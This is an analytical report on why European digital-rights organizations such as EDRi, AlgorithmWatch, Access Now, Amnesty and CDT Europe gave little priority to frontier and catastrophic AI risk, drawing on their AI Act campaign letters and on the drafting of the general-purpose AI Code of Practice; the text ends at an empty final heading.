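# Why European rights organizations gave little attention to frontier and catastrophic AI risk

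## The organizations, the risks and how the explanations can be tested

The AI Act is the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Non-profit groups that defend rights such as privacy and non-discrimination lobbied over it for three years and helped shape its bans and the duties it sets for risky uses. They campaigned far less on the large-scale dangers of the most capable AI systems, such as help with building weapons or a loss of human control over the systems. Other non-profits, most of them newer to Brussels, worked on those dangers. In *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, Fenner (2026) calls this division a "fundamental cleavage" within civil society.

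There are at least five possible explanations. The rights groups may prioritize documented harms. They may rely on legal methods developed for data protection and surveillance. They may lack staff for the subject or have funders who want other work. They may distrust the large technology companies that warn of catastrophe. They may also distrust effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and that has funded much work on AI risk. Critics call the groups' limited attention neglect, which implies that they made a mistake, but that is disputed.

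### The organizations

European rights organizations are non-profit groups that defend fundamental rights in EU technology policy. Fundamental rights are the rights in the EU Charter, including privacy, non-discrimination, free expression and a fair trial.

The largest organization is European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network founded in June 2002 according to the development-sector website Devex (*European Digital Rights*). EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 47 members, 12 affiliates and 9 observers, and a Brussels office of 20 people in April 2026, seven of them in policy. Most members are national groups, such as Bits of Freedom in the Netherlands, the Panoptykon Foundation in Poland and epicenter.works in Austria. Others, such as the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), work across Europe. Only members vote at the general assembly, but observers may join discussions of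 EDRi's positions (EDRi, *Our Network*). EDRi also coordinates a wider coalition on AI. In *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (2024), Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues thank the coalition's members for their help.

AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making, belongs to no other organization, including the EDRi network, so EDRi's positions do not bind it. It was founded in 2017, is based in Berlin and had 26 employees and interns in June 2026, according to its *Transparency & Governance reporting*. Its income in 2025 was about €2.0 million, nearly all of it from grants (AlgorithmWatch, 2026).

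Three more are the European arms of larger bodies:

- **Access Now** is a global organization with a Brussels office. The European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from 20 foundations for groups of this kind, describes its work in *Interview with Fanny Hidvegi, Access Now*: technical support for people at risk, grants, legal action and the RightsCon conference, with AI and data protection among the concerns of the Brussels team. It is a full member of EDRi, which files it under "European" all the same.
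- **Amnesty International** is a global human-rights organization with an EU office. It is only an observer in EDRi.
- **CDT Europe** is the European side of the Centre for Democracy & Technology, which has offices in Washington and Brussels, as CDT Europe (2025) explains. It has its own governing board, according to CDT Europe's *Europe Office*, and does not appear on EDRi's network list.

These groups often act together. On 30 November 2021, 115 organizations called for an AI Act that puts fundamental rights first. epicenter.works' *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) lists the ten that drafted the text. They were EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, three national digital-rights groups, the European Disability Forum, Fair Trials (criminal justice), PICUM (undocumented migrants) and ANEC (consumers). The last four are useful for testing the explanations because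 they did not begin as digital-rights groups.

AI safety organizations are groups whose main concern is severe harm from highly capable AI. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has lobbied on the AI Act since the Act's early stages. The Future Society also has American roots and works in Brussels. Pour Demain is a Swiss think tank, and PauseAI is a protest movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023. Fenner describes the safety groups as US-based and more recently founded than the digital-rights groups. The Future of Life Institute is US-based, but Pour Demain and PauseAI are not. Whether the safety groups are newer depends on which groups are compared, since the Future of Life Institute dates from 2014 and is older than AlgorithmWatch.

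### The risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023, while the European Parliament was still working on its version of the AI Act, but it would not be one today.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale. Suppose someone with modest training wants to grow and release a dangerous virus, and an AI model provides the troubleshooting that once required an experienced virologist. Millions of people could die, though humanity would still recover.

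Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that involves human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. For example, AI systems might take control of weapons and infrastructure, and people might never be able to switch them off again. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The executives' signatures are relevant to the explanation that rights organizations gave the risk little attention because they distrusted AI companies.

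Documented harm, by contrast, is harm to identifiable people that is already on record, as when a benefits office's software wrongly flags a family as likely fraudsters because of where the parents were born. The AI Act also uses the term systemic risk for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models, including risk to health, safety, security and fundamental rights. This covers both the virus example and large-scale discrimination. A rights group can therefore work on systemic risk without addressing catastrophic risk, which makes it easy to overcount or undercount what these groups did.

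### How the AI Act is built, and when it applies

The Act regulates most AI by its use and bans a short list of uses. ECNL's *Integrating civic space safeguards in technology regulation in the EU* cites real-time facial recognition by police and software that predicts which individuals will commit crimes as examples of banned uses, but criticizes far-reaching exceptions for law enforcement, migration and national security. High-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, are allowed under certain conditions, and public authorities must assess how such systems affect fundamental rights before using them. General-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into many companies' products, have separate rules that apply to the maker however the model is used. Makers must document their models, with some relief for open-source ones. Makers of the most capable models must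 also test for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Article 51 presumes that a model is in this top class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A voluntary Code of Practice from 2025 describes how makers can meet these duties.

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 without any rules specific to general-purpose models. Member states and the Parliament added such rules later, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made them one of the hardest points to settle. EDRi dates the final deal to 8 December 2023 and the Parliament's approval to 13 March 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties with fines on 2 August 2026. Most rules for high-risk uses were due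 to start the same day. But on 7 May 2026 the EU institutions agreed on the AI Omnibus, an amending law that EDRi urged lawmakers to reject as a rollback of safeguards. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the high-risk rules will now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The part of the Act closest to catastrophic risk therefore became enforceable 16 months before the earlier of those dates, when the first of the delayed rules that the rights groups had fought for will apply.

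### What "neglect" can mean

An organization accused of neglecting frontier and catastrophic AI risk may have said nothing about it, decided after consideration not to prioritize it, or worked on the same dangers under other names. Each case needs a different explanation, but critics tend not to distinguish them.

EDRi does not mention highly capable AI in the five objectives of its strategy for 2025 to 2030, which concern surveillance, democratic accountability, the dominance of the tech giants, the health of the network and systemic change. Yet the members' list of hoped-for results includes a line that technology should not replace human decision-making, which many safety researchers would endorse. EDRi also drew up scenarios of the next five years for the first time, so the network does think ahead. It is hard to tell why the objectives omit highly capable AI. Nobody may have raised the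 subject, someone may have raised it and lost the argument, or nobody may have had time for it.

AlgorithmWatch was more explicit about its reasons. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) state that the organization takes long-term risks from powerful AI seriously and explain why its work will stay on present and near-future problems. They argue against a way of setting priorities in which even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied across endless future generations, outweighs every present concern. Whether or not the argument is sound, the nine-page paper shows that AlgorithmWatch considered these risks and gave them lower priority rather than overlooking them.

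Work that may address catastrophic risk under another name is the hardest to judge. Amnesty International (2023) published a letter against a blanket exemption from the AI Act for national security, and EDRi's site carried a similar warning about leaving military AI out of European rules. Those demands bear on AI weapons, which are a catastrophic-risk issue. But the letter's example is Pegasus, spyware that EU governments used against journalists and opposition politicians, and its argument concerns the rule of law. A fair test is whether the danger would shrink if the group got what it asked for. Case-by-case scrutiny of security uses would probably help a little with AI weapons, but it would do nothing about a private company that trains a model capable of helping with a bioweapon.

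### What each explanation predicts

An organization's stated reason for giving a subject little attention is evidence of the cause, but not proof. Groups rarely announce that they skipped a subject because they lacked a grant. A better test is to work out what else should be true if an explanation is right, and then check whether it is.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
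|---|---|---|
| Priority for documented harm | Positions move when the evidence does: once frontier systems hurt identifiable people, the groups take up the subject | Strong new evidence changes nothing, or the same groups campaign early against other harms that nobody has yet recorded |
| Inherited legal methods | Groups without a data-protection tradition, such as consumer or disability bodies, take a different line | Those groups take the same line |
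| Funding and staff | Positions follow funders, and new money or staff brings new work on frontier risk | Groups with very different income agree, or a group's position is older than the grant that supposedly caused it |
| Distrust of large technology companies | The groups dismiss the companies' warnings but still back binding rules on frontier developers | They oppose or ignore such rules, even where the companies fight them |
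| Distrust of effective altruism | The same measure fares better when another sponsor proposes it | The groups treat the measure alike whoever proposes it |

Some of these explanations are easier to test than others. If funders set the agenda, Bits of Freedom and AlgorithmWatch should differ somewhere in their priorities, because their funding differs. Bits of Freedom has thousands of individual donors as well as grants and accepts no money from governments or Big Tech, according to its *Annual report 2025*, whereas AlgorithmWatch relies on grants and names a German federal ministry among its main funders. A lack of staff often accompanies pressure from funders, but the two explanations lead to different predictions. A group that only lacks staff should welcome frontier work once it can hire, while a group whose funders object should not. The explanation based on effective altruism is the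 hardest to test because two sponsors rarely propose exactly the same measure in the same month.

The ten drafters had their common agenda for the AI Act in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT and a year and a half before the extinction statement, so annoyance at the chief executives who signed that statement cannot have produced the agenda. It could still explain why the agenda did not change afterwards.

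The explanations are also compatible with one another. The AlgorithmWatch paper contains at least four of them. Loi and colleagues want attention on concrete harms, argue that rights do not fit into cost-benefit calculations, suspect that talk of extinction suits AI companies because it threatens no current business model, and object to the ideas and money of effective altruism. Quoting the paper is therefore weak evidence for any one of these explanations over the others. One cause can also reinforce another. For example, a foundation that cares about discrimination may fund groups with cases to show, and those groups may then hire lawyers who know discrimination law. Ten years later, the groups' focus on discrimination can look like a choice made purely on principle.

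No published survey or interview study appears to have asked these organizations why they prioritized some AI risks over others. Fenner comes closest. In an earlier version of her work, based on policy and campaign documents, she argues that institutional, organizational and financial factors can account for the split between rights groups and AI-focused groups. This lends some support to the explanations based on methods and money, but documents are better evidence of how a group frames an issue than of why.

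The existing interview studies covered related subjects. For *Platform governance and civil society organisations*, Siapera and Farries (2025) interviewed five senior people at five leading EU digital-rights groups in March and April 2024. They found agreement on core rights that predate the platforms, but division over whether to reform the big platforms or dismantle them. The study was about social media and similar services, and with only five interviews, they call it exploratory. For *Beyond Code*, a student project in Geneva, Ki, Long and colleagues (2024) interviewed six people from groups active on the AI Act or the Council of Europe's AI convention. The obstacles they found were technical discussions that were hard to follow, dominant companies and a shortage of money. This is evidence of how hard it was to take part, and it fits the staffing explanation, but nobody asked the six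 how they chose which risks to work on. A survey by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil-society groups, drew 293 responses on how AI affects its members' own work and how they campaign on it, which is even less relevant to how groups choose risks.

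## What the organizations have said and done about frontier risk

The fullest record of what European rights organizations wanted from AI law is the set of at least seven joint letters and statements they published between July and December 2023. The Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states, were then negotiating the final text of the AI Act in closed meetings called trilogues. ChatGPT and the extinction statement had both come out by then, so the groups almost certainly knew about frontier risk.

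### The negotiations of 2023

The largest of these, with 150 signatories, came out on 12 July, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2023). The full text, in Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues* (2023), lists 13 drafters, including EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty, and contains 18 demands. Eight concern people's ability to find out about AI systems and challenge them, for example through published impact assessments and a right to complain. Another eight concern police, migration and security agencies, and include a full ban on identifying people in public by their faces or other bodily features. Only one of the 18 is about general-purpose AI.

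The groups asked for "a clear set of obligations" on the makers of general-purpose systems, so that smaller companies and users would not end up with duties better suited to the original developer. A town council that buys a chatbot, for example, cannot check how the developer trained the underlying model, but the developer can. This reasoning is about who does the compliance work, not about weapons or loss of control. Still, the groups were asking for binding duties on companies such as OpenAI four months before three governments tried to remove those duties from the text. If the test is whether meeting the demand would reduce the danger, it counts in the groups' favour.

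EDRi's public case for the statement was about AI's present effects. *All eyes on EU* (Chander, 2023), a newspaper article published the same day, described AI as technology "already having a far-reaching impact on people's lives".

The next texts were narrower. One, with 118 signatories, dealt with a single article. The Commission had proposed that any system built for a listed purpose, such as assessing job-seekers, would count as high-risk. Amnesty International's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* explains that the Parliament's version let developers declare that their own system posed no significant risk, and gave an authority three months to respond. The signatories objected that a company should not decide whether the law applies to it. The same objection applies to frontier developers that set their own safety thresholds, but the signatories did not make that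 connection.

A September statement in Amnesty International's *EU policymakers* (2023), backed by 115 groups and individuals, is entirely about police, migration and national security. Its annex proposes changes to the draft article by article, such as adding border drones and thermal cameras to the high-risk list because they can lead to violent interception of asylum seekers. More than sixty organizations wrote again on 28 September about transparency and access to justice, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, some sixty organisations call for mandatory impact assessments*. On 23 October, 12 groups told the Parliament's two lead negotiators in Amnesty International's *Open Letter* (2023) that a deal without the key rights protections would waste two and a half years of work.

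In November the dispute shifted to foundation models, roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper on 18 November proposing a code of conduct instead of rules in the law. Euronews (2023) described these models as the sticking point in talks that had seemed close to consensus at the end of October. Negotiators could have dropped binding duties on frontier developers from the Act in the three weeks after the paper circulated, so what the rights groups did in that period is probably the best single test of how much they cared about those duties.

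Amnesty International responded in *EU* (2023), in which its secretary general, Agnès Callamard, accused the three governments of bowing to the tech industry by opposing regulation of foundation models. But her examples of harm all came from surveillance, policing, welfare and borders, and the document does not explain what is dangerous about foundation models.

Open Future, an EDRi member that works on open-source technology and the digital commons, defended a tiered scheme in *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate*, with transparency and documentation duties for every foundation model and some heavier duties for those used at scale. It had proposed key elements of this scheme in July. The heavier duties depended on how widely a model was used rather than how capable it was, so a model available to only a few customers could avoid them even if it could help someone make a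 virus.

The joint letters from those weeks were about policing and migration control. On 28 November, *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), published by the European Network Against Racism (ENAR), attacked the Council's exemptions for police and migration control. On 8 December, the day of the final deal, EuroMed Rights' *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023) opposed police uses of AI and did not mention foundation models. It carried the names of 55 organizations and 26 individuals, while the same letter in ARTICLE 19's *EU* lists 60 organizations.

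This is defensible as a tactic. Governments were pressing in the same negotiation to allow predictive policing and emotion recognition, and few other lobbies in Brussels would have prioritised the bans. The Parliament was already fighting for rules on foundation models. Joint letters also tend to cover only what every signatory cares about, and the December signatories included a sex workers' alliance and a Greek refugee forum. The letters are therefore good evidence of the coalition's priorities under pressure, but weaker evidence of any one member's views on frontier AI.

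### Amnesty's reply to the extinction statement

In June 2023, Eliza Campbell of Amnesty International USA and Michael Kleinman, director of Amnesty's Silicon Valley Initiative, addressed extinction directly in Amnesty International's *Global*, an opinion piece that ran on Al Jazeera. They saw a "brutal double irony" in the extinction statement, because the people warning about the end of civilization were the ones building the technology, and their companies had the power to make sure it did no harm.

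Campbell and Kleinman did not dismiss the warning, and they rejected complacency as well as cynicism. They wanted companies to carry out human rights due diligence at once. In this procedure, which comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a company looks for, discloses and corrects harm its products cause or might cause. They also wanted developers to consult marginalized communities while designing products, and they told the human rights movement to "step up" with research and advocacy that would anticipate what generative AI might do.

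Campbell and Kleinman base their argument on earlier failures of foresight. When social media and mobile phones were new, hardly anyone predicted Facebook's part in the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya in Myanmar in 2017, or spyware that can listen through a journalist's phone around the clock. If the worst harms of a new technology are hard to foresee, waiting until someone has documented them is a poor policy. The same reasoning could easily apply to catastrophic risk, but Campbell and Kleinman did not extend it that far. Their example of a harm from ChatGPT was that early versions rated Indigenous women as "worth" less than other people.

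The piece shows that at least someone at Amnesty had noticed the extinction debate, so unawareness cannot explain why the organization gave frontier risk little attention. It is weaker evidence about the EU office, where neither author worked. The July statement, which Amnesty helped draft a few weeks later, does not reflect the call to anticipate.

### EDRi's priorities after the Act

Once the Act was law, the groups had more freedom to choose their subjects. EDRi's *Utopian dreams, sobering reality* (2025) presents an imagined news report from April 2028, when the EU has finally done what civil society wanted. Encryption is about to become a fundamental right in the EU Charter, some member states have brought AI in policing and migration within their national laws, and an expert group is studying AI's effects on the environment. The imagined report does not include safety duties for frontier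 developers. Adding them to a wish list would have taken almost no staff time, so a shortage of people does not obviously explain the omission, although a short web article is hardly a full programme. The second half covers EDRi's actual worries in 2025, which were deregulation, the far right, attacks on NGOs, and the growing role of technology in European defence after Gaza and Ukraine.

According to its annual report, EDRi worked in 2025 on the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act's banned uses, and EDRi says the Commission took up its recommendations "to a large extent". It ran a webinar for groups that wanted seats on the Act's Advisory Forum and helped others respond to a consultation on high-risk systems. With several partners, it fought the use of facial recognition at Pride marches in Budapest and Pécs. The Chaos Computer Club, a German member, filed a complaint about police use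 of Palantir's software in Bavaria.

EDRi had two obvious opportunities to discuss frontier AI in 2025. The first was the AI summit in Paris in February, part of a series that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 with frontier risk as its main subject. EDRi and many of its members attended and worked with national groups to offer a critical view, and its French member La Quadrature du Net launched a coalition against the idea that AI uptake is inevitable. The second was the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July. The annual report mentions the Code only in a list of press coverage, in the headline of a Spanish newspaper article about reactions to it.

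In 2025 the network set up working groups on data retention, environmental justice and the digitalization of public services. Data retention is an old EDRi cause, but environmental justice extends its work. This makes it less plausible that lack of time alone explains the absence of frontier AI. However, an annual report is written to show funders and members what went well, so it would probably leave out a subject that the staff had considered and dropped.

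In November 2025 EDRi organized a letter against the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package of amendments to EU data and AI law. *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights*, which had 133 signatories, demanded that the EU not reopen the existing laws, commit to enforcing them, and respect the democratic process. On AI, it objected that companies could secretly exempt themselves from the high-risk rules, that penalties for selling dangerous systems would come later, and that training large systems uses too much personal data, energy and water. It did not mention the duties to test frontier models for systemic risk.

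A demand to leave the AI Act alone also protects those duties. Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, which EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch also signed, does the same by calling for the Act to be carried out "without delay". But both texts count at best loosely as work on catastrophic risk, because the Omnibus mainly threatened the rules for high-risk uses.

### A small word count

The table lists eleven of these texts. For this report, we searched each one in full, including the signatures, for "existential", "catastrophic", "loss of control", "biological" and "frontier". None contains any of the first four terms. Five contain "frontier", but only in proper names, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, or in the job title of the EU commissioner for digital and frontier technologies. The last column shows whether each text refers to general-purpose, foundation or generative models.

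| Published by | Document | Date | Author or signatories | Refers to such models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International | Opinion piece on the extinction statement | June 2023 | Two staff members | Yes, throughout |
| Amnesty International | Statement on the trilogues | July 2023 | 150 organizations | Yes, in one demand of 18 |
| Amnesty International | Statement on the high-risk loophole | Summer 2023 | 118 organizations | No |
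| Amnesty International | Statement on police technology | September 2023 | 115 groups and individuals | No |
| Amnesty International | Letter to the Parliament's negotiators | October 2023 | 12 organizations | No |
| Amnesty International | Press statement on France, Germany and Italy | November 2023 | Amnesty alone | Yes |
| EuroMed Rights | Letter on police AI | December 2023 | 55 organizations, 26 individuals | No |
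| EDRi | Article on hopes and worries | April 2025 | EDRi alone | No |
| EDRi | Letter on the Digital Omnibus | November 2025 | 133 organizations | Not by name |
| EDRi | Annual report for 2025 | 2026 | EDRi alone | No |
| Access Now | Announcement of a statement on AI in warfare | Undated | Access Now, for over 200 groups and individuals | No |

The count has serious limits. The eleven texts are not a random sample, and most are campaign documents about the AI Act. The set leaves out the texts in which members did discuss frontier risk, such as AlgorithmWatch's 2025 position paper, a 2024 Access Now article and CDT Europe's submission on the Code of Practice. Keywords can also miss relevant discussion, as in Amnesty's opinion piece, which quotes the extinction statement in its first sentence but contains none of the five terms. The count supports only the narrower claim that catastrophic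 risk was not part of what these groups asked for together.

### Who signed whose letters

Another sign of interest in frontier risk is whether rights organizations signed other groups' appeals. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN on 22 September 2025, is an appeal for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. Two AI safety non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, organized it with a research center at Berkeley. A rights group could have signed it without much change to its usual language. The campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) lists systematic human rights abuses alongside engineered pandemics and loss of human control. Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, is among the campaign's best-known supporters.

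The same release counts 70 signatory organizations but does not name them, so it does not show whether EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty or CDT Europe signed. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published a month later, calls for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at almost everything until there is strong public support and scientific agreement that it is safe. It is even weaker evidence of these organizations' positions because it collects signatures from individuals, and a staff member's signature would not commit their employer.

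Checking whether AI safety organizations signed the rights groups' letters is more informative. The Future of Life Institute, The Future Society, Pour Demain and PauseAI are missing from all six of the rights groups' signatory lists in the table. The 133 organizations on the Omnibus letter include trade unions, environmental groups and an Austrian small farmers' association, so the coalition was not limited to privacy specialists. Nobody has published whom EDRi invited, and an AI safety organization might have had no view on tracking cookies or data protection. Even so, the two sides did not sign together, although both had a stake in keeping the AI Act intact.

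### Military AI and autonomous weapons

The organizations' clearest work on large-scale danger concerns war, though they don't call it frontier risk. In *AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, Access Now, Amnesty and more than 200 other groups and individuals call for an end to AI in the military "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. They want companies to stop supplying systems for that purpose and governments to disclose how they use AI in combat. Marwa Fatafta, who leads Access Now's policy work on the Middle East and North Africa, calls the race to militarize AI a threat to "global peace and security". Her colleague Giulio Coppi argues that AI companies skip testing by claiming their products are too new and complex to treat like other military systems. He wants developers to design such systems to avoid harming civilians, or not to build them.

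An AI safety researcher could agree with most of that. If armies removed human judgement from targeting, a software error could kill many people before anyone intervened, and two automated forces might escalate a conflict faster than their governments could stop it. A halt would reduce those dangers, but the campaign draws its evidence from Gaza, Lebanon and Iran, where people have already died, and bases its legal case on the law of armed conflict. Like Amnesty's letter on national security, the campaign would not affect civilian models.

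Amnesty and Human Rights Watch have also campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapons through Stop Killer Robots, a coalition launched in 2013, when weapons that choose and attack targets without human control were still largely hypothetical. This is a much better example of acting before harm occurs than anything in the AI Act letters. Large rights organizations can campaign against a future technology, at least when the danger is easy to picture and the subject is already covered by a body of law, in this case the law of war.

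The EDRi office does little of this work itself. Its annual report lists militarization among the areas that members lead. At a Brussels conference in May 2025, Access Now raised the role of EU tech companies and EU funding in Gaza, and a Slovenian affiliate held a talk on Israel's use of AI.

### Which kind of neglect fits which organization

Of these organizations, EDRi as a network has said the least about frontier risk. It backed duties for general-purpose models in 2023 and defended the whole AI Act in 2025, but its joint campaigns did not present catastrophic risk as a reason for either. Members have said more on their own than through the network's common positions, as Open Future's work on foundation models shows.

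AlgorithmWatch's position paper shows that it deliberately gave frontier risk little attention. Access Now also addressed the debate, in its 2024 article. Access Now's campaign on AI in warfare overlaps with catastrophic risk, but only for weapons. Amnesty is similar, though it has worked on autonomous weapons for longer, and in 2023 two of its staff members urged the movement to look ahead.

CDT Europe is the hardest to accuse of neglect in any sense. Like the others, it signed the December 2023 letter and the Omnibus letter, but it also made a submission on the Code of Practice. The national groups, such as Bits of Freedom, Panoptykon and epicenter.works, appear in this record mostly as signatories of joint texts. Their signatures show what they were willing to endorse, but not whether they ever debated frontier AI.

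## Documented harm first, and the dispute over the Code of Practice

European rights organizations usually explain the low priority they gave frontier risk by arguing that proven harm should come first. AI systems already hurt people in ways researchers can demonstrate, and companies and regulators can only deal with so many problems at once. The argument is stronger than its critics tend to admit. It was tested in practice when the drafters of the Code of Practice had to decide which dangers every maker of a top-tier model must look for.

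### The case for starting with proven harm

Sexual images made without consent are a good example. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) describes apps built on AI models that "undress" photographs of adults and children. People have already been harmed, and part of the cause is known, because some popular models were trained on datasets that contained images of child abuse. Outside researchers could find such images in one well-known dataset, LAION-5B, only because it was open to them. Most developers keep their training data private, so only they can check it, and a rule requiring them to do so could do some good quickly.

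Regulators can also use evidence to decide what to demand. If a model rates job applicants differently by ethnicity, a tester can measure the gap, the maker can try to close it, and the tester can measure again. This is much harder for a system that might one day escape human control. A company ordered to reduce such a vague risk may write a long report without making the system much safer.

The other half of the argument is about limited staff. A small developer may have two people to handle every kind of risk. The AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, is also short-staffed. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025), a policy brief for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, urges it to hire more technical experts and points to the 250 employees of Britain's AI Security Institute. If staff time is that scarce, working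 on a hypothetical virus leaves less time to help the people in the photographs.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make an academic version of the case. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They argue that because nobody can prove or disprove such scenarios, attention should move from the worst imaginable outcome to how society uses AI now, including who owns the infrastructure and whom the police use AI on. The review covers English-language papers in two academic databases as of September 2024, so it misses much of the evidence on what frontier models can do, which comes from tests that companies and government institutes publish themselves. Its criticism of the scholarly literature is fair, but it doesn't settle how dangerous the models are.

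An obvious objection to "proven harm first" is that a catastrophe leaves no record until it has happened, so applying the rule strictly would always rank extinction last. *Big bang, low bar* is a philosopher's answer to a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. Its title refers to the principle that the larger the possible harm, the less probable it has to be before we take it seriously. Engineers already design nuclear power stations against accidents that have never occurred.

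So the disagreement depends largely on two factual questions: how good the evidence of catastrophic risk is, and whether attention to that risk takes anything away from people AI is hurting now.

### CDT Europe and the first draft

The Commission appointed independent experts to write the Code in four groups, three of which dealt with systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about human extinction from AI, chaired one of the groups. Close to 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment. The Code is voluntary, but it gives companies that follow it a ready-made way to show that they obey the AI Act, so participants had reason to dispute which risks it listed.

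The first draft of the Code of Practice, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks, with cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at the top and discrimination last. CDT Europe told the drafters that this was "backwards", because it put speculative risks ahead of "actual risks being posed here and now".

The objection concerned marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what existing technology already allows. If someone can find instructions for making a poison in a library, a chatbot that repeats them adds little danger. CDT Europe saw no clear evidence that "current or imminent models" added much danger from weapons or cyberattacks. Without such evidence, it argued, devoting extensive resources to those risks would waste companies' limited capacity, especially at small firms and open-source projects. It called loss of control "quite fuzzily conceptualised"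 and doubted that anyone knew how to measure or reduce it.

CDT Europe cited two 2024 sources for the lack of evidence, a paper by Kapoor and colleagues and a report by a US government agency. Both were about openly released models. The word "imminent" was the weak point in the submission, because finding little evidence of a danger is different from finding evidence that the danger is small, and neither source could provide much evidence about models that did not exist yet.

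CDT Europe asked the drafters to rank the list of risks from least to most speculative, or else to state that the order meant nothing, but it did not ask them to delete the catastrophic risks. It also wanted a broader entry on discrimination. The draft covered only "large-scale" and "illegal" discrimination, and CDT Europe objected that "large-scale" could exclude bias against small minorities and that the law on illegal discrimination was still unsettled. It asked for new entries on child sexual abuse material, sexual images made without consent, invasions of privacy and mass surveillance.

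CDT Europe did not hold every risk to the same standard. In its entry on mass surveillance, it cited no case in which a general-purpose model had carried out such surveillance. It reasoned that models absorb personal data from many sources and are "therefore capable" of processing it on a large scale. The group had found this kind of argument from capability too weak when it was applied to weapons. The argument may well be right about surveillance, but the group accepted it for a familiar danger and rejected it for an unfamiliar one, so it was not guided by evidence alone.

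CDT Europe also wrote in its submission that the same biology can help with a vaccine or a weapon, so a vague duty to reduce weapons risk could lead models to refuse legitimate scientific questions. Similarly, a duty to prevent "manipulation" could cover an ordinary election campaign. These worries about free expression would remain even if the danger were certain, and they are a reason to define catastrophic risks narrowly rather than to give them lower priority.

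### How discrimination became optional

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had five risks in its top tier: cyber offence, weapons, large-scale manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination, and loss of human oversight. Discrimination had moved up to fourth and loss of oversight had dropped to last, but the words "large-scale" and "illegal" remained. A second tier of "additional risks for consideration" included privacy, surveillance and sexual abuse material. Signatories had to consider these when looking for further systemic risks, but did not have to treat them as systemic.

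Torchio and Goodgeri write that the second draft introduced the tiers and made large-scale discrimination optional. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, two of whom took part in the drafting process, write that the tiers appeared in the first draft and that discrimination was demoted in the third. The second draft lists large-scale discrimination among the risks that signatories "commit to treating" as systemic, so Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues are right about discrimination.

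The second draft is also the best evidence that the two agendas could fit in one document. Its list of model tendencies that may cause systemic risk includes discriminatory bias alongside deception and power-seeking. Its practical criteria for the top tier are that major international frameworks recognize the risk, that a model's maker can assess it, and that someone has shown how to assess at least part of it. Discrimination meets those criteria at least as well as loss of control does.

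The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, cut the compulsory list of risks to four: weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It put discrimination on a list of optional risks, along with sexual abuse material and risks to privacy, free expression, the environment and democratic processes.

| Version | Risks that every maker of a top-tier model must assess | Place of discrimination |
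|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six, with cyber offence and weapons at the top | Last of the six |
| Second draft, winter 2024–25 | Five | Fourth of the five |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | Optional |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four, plus any others that the maker's own analysis finds to be systemic | Depends on that analysis |

For each risk labelled compulsory, a company had to define levels of danger and say in advance which level it would not accept. It also had to identify a process for deciding not to release a model it could not make safe enough. It could skip all of this for optional risks.

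The drafters had a legal reason for making some risks optional. Article 3 of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A weak model from 2021 can produce output as prejudiced as the newest model's, so on this reading prejudice is not specific to the frontier, whereas serious help with a bioweapon might be. The drafters added that other EU laws dealt better with the optional risks. The reading is defensible, but the same definition also names harm to fundamental rights, so both sides could cite it.

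### The replies of March 2025

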